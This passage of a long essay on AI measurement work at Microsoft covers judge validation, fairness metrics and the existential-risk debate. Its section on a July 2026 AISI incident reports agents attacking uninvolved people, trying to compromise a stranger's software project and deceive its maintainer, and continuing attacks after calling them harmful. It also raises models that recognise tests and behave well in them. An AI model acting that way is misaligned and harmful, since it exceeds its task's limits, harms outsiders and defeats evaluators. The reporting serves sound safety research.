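Testers normally validate an automated judge by comparing its ratings with people's, but this can mislead them when more than one rating is reasonable. Suppose a chatbot calls a disabled athlete inspirational. A person and an automated judge might both find "demeaning" and "harmless" defensible, but if each must choose one and they choose differently, they will seem to disagree. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) proposes that raters mark every answer they find reasonable. In experiments with eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, judges chosen by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by the new one. On a task about fluency, one standard measure of agreement ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet,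 and choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points of error to the estimated share of fluent text.

The existing datasets contained only one answer per person, so the researchers had to simulate, under a range of assumptions, how people would have marked more than one. It is therefore uncertain how large the effect is among real raters. The problem takes fairly little work to fix, though. Having people rate just 100 items in both ways worked almost as well as having complete data, and a clearly defined "maybe" option would often be enough.

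### STAC's work inside Microsoft

Wallach founded STAC, the applied team, in 2022 to put this kind of measurement into practice. According to Microsoft Research's *STAC* page, the team's researchers, applied scientists and linguists work closely with FATE. Ray describes the process in *Measurement is the key to helping keep AI on track*, a Microsoft feature from September 2024. Customers, researchers or the company's red team report a problem, such as a system that shows only men as chief executives. STAC defines the risk, labels the system's responses and scores them, then measures again after other teams have built a fix. Managers use the results to help decide whether a system is ready for release.

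In 2023 the team worked with the office of Microsoft's chief accessibility officer on how AI systems represent people with disabilities, and consulted leaders from the disability community. It also helped develop the safety evaluations in Azure AI Studio, a Microsoft service for building AI applications. In these evaluations, an AI model simulates a user trying to get, for instance, sexual content, and then rates the responses against guidelines based on a systematized concept. Experts regularly audit the ratings, which is important because an unchecked model can badly distort the results.

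The Azure tool is the best public evidence that the team changed a product, because Microsoft's customers can use it on their own chatbots. There is much less evidence that any chatbot became safer as a result. Ray gives no figures from before and after a fix and names no product that Microsoft held back because of a measurement. Microsoft may well have such cases and prefer not to publish them.

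### Objections

The most practical objection is that the approach demands too much time, expertise and work. Jacobs and Wallach admit that checking validity can take a lot of time. Wallach and colleagues say a developer can use the framework without hiring a social scientist, though they recommend consulting some for high-stakes uses. They agree that changing the field's habits would be a lot of work, but say that any other way of improving evaluation would be too.

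In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the effort by having AI write the definitions. They used OpenAI's o3 model both with a single prompt and in a more elaborate process where AI agents reviewed the literature, played a panel of experts and revised a draft. An expert on hateful rhetoric and an expert on empathy in chatbots then scored the results from 1 to 5, along with a definition the team had adapted from a published paper.

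On hateful rhetoric, all three definitions got the lowest score for clarity. On empathy, the single prompt scored 4 for clarity, the published definition 2 and the elaborate method 1. Apart from that last score, both AI methods did at least as well as the published definitions on clarity, level of detail and ease of turning the definition into a test. But the elaborate method did worse at documenting where its decisions came from. This is weak evidence about which method is best, because there was only one expert per topic and both were co-authors. It does suggest that AI can produce a usable first draft, and that the published definitions were not very precise, at least once the team had forced them into its format.

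Speed is a harder problem than the group's replies suggest. A good definition of demeaning text can be used for many models, so the work of writing it is spread over years. But a judge's error rates can differ between systems, so someone has to check them again for each new model. Developers who release models every few months will be tempted to skip this check.

Another objection is that people will never agree on what fairness is, so there is nothing definite to measure. Jacobs and Wallach accept that people will never agree, and ask only that researchers state which meaning they are using. Their example is COMPAS, which journalists found wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, answered that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for either group.

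A tool can be right equally often about the people it flags in two groups, yet wrongly flag a larger share of the people who won't reoffend in one of them. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend and 20 of 100 in another, and a tool flags 80% of the reoffenders in each group and is right about 80% of the people it flags. In the first group it flags 40 reoffenders and 10 others, or 20% of those who won't reoffend. In the second it flags 16 reoffenders and 4 others, or 5% of those who won't. More careful measurement can't settle which kind of equality matters more. Jacobs and Wallach call this a disagreement about values, and want people to argue about it openly rather than in the language of mathematics. That seems right, but it leaves open who gets to choose, and inside a company it will usually be the company.

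Finally, rough tests may be good enough. Wallach and colleagues describe this as the view that current evaluations "kind of work", and reply that this is no longer enough now that so many people use the systems. The reply is stronger for some purposes than for others. If scores on a loosely defined mathematics benchmark predict which models mathematicians find useful, the benchmark has predictive validity, and developers can reasonably use it to guide their work. A stereotype test has no such outside check unless somebody links its scores to what happens to people. Wallach and colleagues also acknowledge that better measurements do not automatically lead to better products or policies.

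### Use outside Microsoft

Other researchers have taken up the approach, mostly since 2025. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's kinds of validity to automated judges. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) uses the four levels to work out what a definition of unfairness has to specify. The *Fairness in Machine Learning* page of Fairlearn's user guide also teaches construct validity from Jacobs and Wallach's paper, but Fairlearn began at Microsoft, so this is weaker evidence of outside interest.

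The largest study of the problem, *Measuring what Matters* (2025), systematically reviews 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. It warns that weak links between a test and the ability it is supposed to measure can misdirect research and policy, and includes a checklist for people who build benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) uses convergent and discriminant validity to examine 56 benchmarks, and cites Alaa and colleagues, who call for medical benchmarks to put construct validity first.

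The group cannot take credit for all of these ideas. The first two papers build on its own work, but psychologists were writing about construct validity in 1955, and anyone who tests language models could have gone directly to them. All of this research is about how people should evaluate AI, and it is much easier to publish a checklist than to get a developer to delay a release because its test was invalid.

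## The debate over existential risk

FATE has no common position on existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Since at least 2016, Crawford has criticised the way people talk about it, and boyd, who worked alongside the group, has a different criticism. These are their own views and don't indicate what Wallach or Barocas thinks.

### Crawford and boyd on AI's future

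Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had been warning that machines might one day outgrow human control. In a June 2016 essay in The New York Times, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, Crawford called this worry a distraction from the discrimination that software was already causing in policing, hiring and advertising. She added that the loudest people in the debate were affluent white men, and that they perhaps had little else to fear from AI.

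That October, she and the law professor Ryan Calo made a similar case to scientists in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, published in *Nature*. They wrote that hospitals and courts were already using AI, but researchers had no agreed methods for assessing its lasting effects on people. They quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who had joked that people worry about computers getting too smart and taking over the world, when the real problem is that they are too stupid and have already taken it over. The best systems can no longer be described as "too stupid", so the argument now has to rest on the harms alone.

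Crawford's concerns have widened since then. In *AI is capable of remarkable feats. And has the power to kill*, Ahmed (2026) reported her remarks at a technology congress in Barcelona in March. She asked the audience to imagine AI agents on the battlefield, and warned that agents with access to people's unsent drafts and deleted images would upend privacy. She thinks it is a mistake to compare agents with human intelligence, and would rather ask what they are doing and how to track it. Her main worry was "accountability laundering", in which the designer, the company that deploys an agent, its business customer and the user can each blame someone else. She proposes building systems that trace where each decision was made.

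Some of these dangers are lethal, and some lie mostly in the future, so Crawford is no longer simply contrasting present harms with future ones. But she still sees the danger in who has the power to set the rules, and nothing in Ahmed's account concerns extinction.

boyd's complaint is about certainty. boyd (2024), in *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, criticised people who treat one outcome of a technology as inevitable, whether they expect social media to connect the world or to destroy democracy. A new technology makes some futures easier to reach and others harder, much as chemotherapy changes a patient's prospects without fixing them. A good doctor watches how the patient responds and adjusts the treatment. boyd wanted society to do the same with AI, and was surprised that people who predicted huge disruptions were building so little to check whether they were happening.

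This argument differs from the distraction argument because boyd accepts that both the best and the worst cases could happen. It also doesn't apply to many people who worry about extinction, because they already think in probabilities. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance that human-level AI leads to an outcome such as extinction at 5%.

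Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), extend the complaint to AI's critics. They analysed one text each from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster progress; and DAIR, the institute Gebru founded after leaving Google. They conclude that all three treat AI's course as fixed. Their evidence fits this conclusion poorly. They report that DAIR describes AI as something people can reshape or refuse, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls for an international effort to halt or strictly regulate it, which would be pointless if the outcome were certain.

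### The distraction argument

Many critics of AI companies now make a fuller version of Crawford's 2016 argument. They say that talk of extinction draws limited attention and money away from the harms AI is doing now. They also argue that warning of extinction benefits the companies that do it, because it makes their products sound powerful and gives them a say in the rules. And they say that researchers have documented the present harms, while extinction is speculation.

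Concern about one AI risk can grow without reducing concern about another, even though attention and money are limited. Talk of extinction could draw attention from subjects unrelated to AI, or it could make people more curious about everything AI does.

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction distracts the public from AI's immediate harms in three survey experiments in 2024. The 10,800 participants were American except for 1,500 Britons. Some read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks. Others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were, or how much they would matter. If reading about extinction were a distraction, people who had just done so should have rated the immediate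 harms lower than the control group did.

| Study | Question about immediate harms | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capability | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| 2 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 2 | Impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3 | Capability | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Capability | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
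| 3 | Impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce an effect this large. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold three or four would look significant by luck. Six of the seven effects run counter to distraction. The exception, a drop of 0.42 points in how much people thought immediate harms would matter, narrowly missed the threshold and did not recur in the larger third study.

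The first study's result is the clearest, but it is less solid than it looks. Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a harm, then realised that people might be confusing a harm's likelihood with its severity. They split the question in the later studies. Jacobs and Wallach describe validity problems of this kind.

A harder problem is that respondents can give both kinds of risk a ten on these scales, while a foundation with a fixed budget cannot fund everything. Crawford and Calo were also worried about researchers, whom the experiments did not test. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes made the suitably modest claim that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

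Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised people for long, and that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. This is another reason to doubt that worry about extinction is crowding out the public's other worries, since warnings that do not hold people's attention are unlikely to take up much of it.

The evidence on funding and regulation is more limited and more mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of headlines about extinction, still covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Days later, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work mainly on present harms. But three of the four round tables on risk at the British government's AI summit that November dealt with subjects related to existential risk. These are a few cases from one autumn,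 and nobody can observe what governments and donors would have done without the warnings. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, including the parts on discrimination and dangerous models. Politicians who want little regulation of any kind may be a bigger obstacle to each camp than the other camp is.

Companies' motives are a good reason for suspicion, but a warning can be true even if it is profitable, and companies can profit from silence too. Some of what they do is also costly. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. Still, the companies' motives justify asking for evidence from people who don't sell AI.

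The remaining objection is that existential risk is speculative. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how the public debates such risks, quotes a Nature editorial that contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with serious discussion of "actual risks". Extinction is speculative in the sense that nobody has seen it happen, but that does not make it improbable, and even a small chance of it would be worth some effort to reduce. The researchers' 5% is still an opinion rather than a measured frequency, but people can observe whether AI systems already behave in ways that might lead to a loss of control in more capable systems.

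### The AISI incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well AI agents could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It had given them access to the open internet and turned off some safety filters. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of 122 runs an agent had acted against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test. Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model tried to compromise a stranger's software project and deceive its maintainer. AISI concluded in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no real-world harm resulted.

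*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out whether this was a fluke. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Developer | Model | Attempted the attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32 |
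| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8 |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60 |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1 |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0 |

AI agents have now been documented attacking strangers, without being asked to, in order to finish a task. This makes loss of control much harder to dismiss as science fiction, though it is still a long way from extinction. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and the agents were working under deliberately permissive conditions.

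The incident also fits Crawford's concern about accountability. AISI had left internet access on and Anthropic had trained the model, so each could have blamed the other. Instead, AISI tightened its test environment, Anthropic examined the model's behaviour, and both published what they found. But AISI is a public institute, Anthropic says safety is its mission, and the two were cooperating closely. A business customer whose agent attacked a stranger might be less forthcoming.

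### Two measures that disagreed

During the original incident, Mythos 5 had described the person it was targeting as a simulated character. If the model had simply been mistaken, correcting the mistake should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary of its work from just before the attack and made versions with as many as 16 added pieces of information suggesting or stating that the person was real and had no part in the test. With each version, they let the model carry on, using simulated responses in place of the internet, and separately asked it about the person and the limits of the task.

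After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would do harm and was out of bounds, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section that told it outright not to attack worked much better, though the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate under the ban could be from about 3% to 31%.

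In the terms of FATE's measurement work, the researchers had two indicators of one construct, the model's regard for people outside its task. The indicators gave conflicting results, which is a failure of convergent validity. The most likely explanation is that they measure different things. The model's answers show whether it can recognise harm, while its behaviour shows whether recognising harm affects what it does. AISI defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including within the limits it has been given. Under that definition, a questionnaire about right and wrong lacks content validity because it does not measure how the model acts. A company that relied on such a questionnaire could have concluded that Mythos 5 was safe.

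The wording of the question also affected how common the problem appeared. When the researchers asked whether a real person would be harmed, six of seven models often attacked despite saying yes. When they asked only whether the person was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

The judge, Opus 5, classified all the transcripts, including its own. As with the jailbreak comparisons, its errors may differ between models, so small differences mean little here. A gap as large as that between 60% and 1% is harder to explain by judge error.

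Anthropic's newer models may have scored low because they have become safer, or because they have become better at recognising a test and behaving well in it. They raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell which explanation is right. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret. In 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that its tools were returning fabricated results, so it may have acted differently from how it would with real targets.

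The group's approach therefore applies well to severe risks, at least as a way of finding out what a test has measured, but it has not supplied the tests. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that training may have taught models only to do well on the companies' alignment benchmarks. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Expert Comment*, call for better tools for measuring the safety of advanced AI. Crawford and Calo made much the same complaint in 2016 about AI's effects in hospitals and courts. The two camps disagree about which harms matter most, but both lack adequate ways to measure them.

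Even a valid measurement of today's models would not show what later ones will do. In the 100 scenarios, the attack rate rose with each newer OpenAI model but fell after Mythos 5 among Anthropic's models, so a forecaster could use the same table to predict either a rise or a fall. When Mythos 5 did not attack, it mainly reasoned that a practical obstacle stood in the way, which a more capable model might overcome. Nobody will be able to check forecasts of extinction against the outcome, as researchers can with forecasts of attacks on software.

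### The founders and Microsoft's leaders

Chayes takes extreme risks more seriously than Crawford did in her 2016 essay. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on the safety of the largest AI models in 2024, he asked for expert advice, and Chayes led the work with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out in June 2025, five years after she had left Microsoft. They were unsure whether the predictions of the most extreme harms are right, but wrote that if so, doing nothing now would have extremely serious consequences. They argued that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon go off to know that it would do great damage.

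Their recommendations don't depend on settling the question. They proposed that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders be free to test models, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that companies report serious incidents to the government. One precedent they cited was tobacco companies, which knew about the harm and hid it. Like people who make the distraction argument, they were suspicious of companies, but they worried that a company would say too little about the danger rather than too much.

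Langford argued in a 2026 post for flight recorders and third-party evaluation. A reliable log of an AI agent's actions would give investigators the data they need after an incident, as an aircraft's flight recorder does after a crash. The AISI case supports the idea, since Järviniemi and colleagues write that they could not have analysed the incident without the record of the model's reasoning. But that record was full of bad arguments that the target was simulated, so investigators need a log of what the agent did as well as its stated reasons.

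Some of Microsoft's senior leaders have gone further. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Eric Horvitz, its chief scientific officer, both signed. So did Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Inflection and became head of Microsoft AI the next year. Crawford, one of the company's researchers, was a well-known critic of such warnings. Critics tend to be suspicious when AI executives sign such statements, although many academics with no AI company to promote signed this one too.

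Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani (a lead writer of the California report) and Arvind Narayanan set out a middle position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to transform society and to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence, and they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's abilities. They want to reform institutions, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence.

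This is close to the view of boyd, who in 2024 wanted people to build "frameworks of resilience" instead of predicting the future. The AISI incident complicates the part about pace, because an organisation that delays adopting AI can still be attacked by somebody else's agent. The part about resilience holds up better, since AISI responded with stronger barriers around its tests and closer monitoring, which protect people however the next model behaves.
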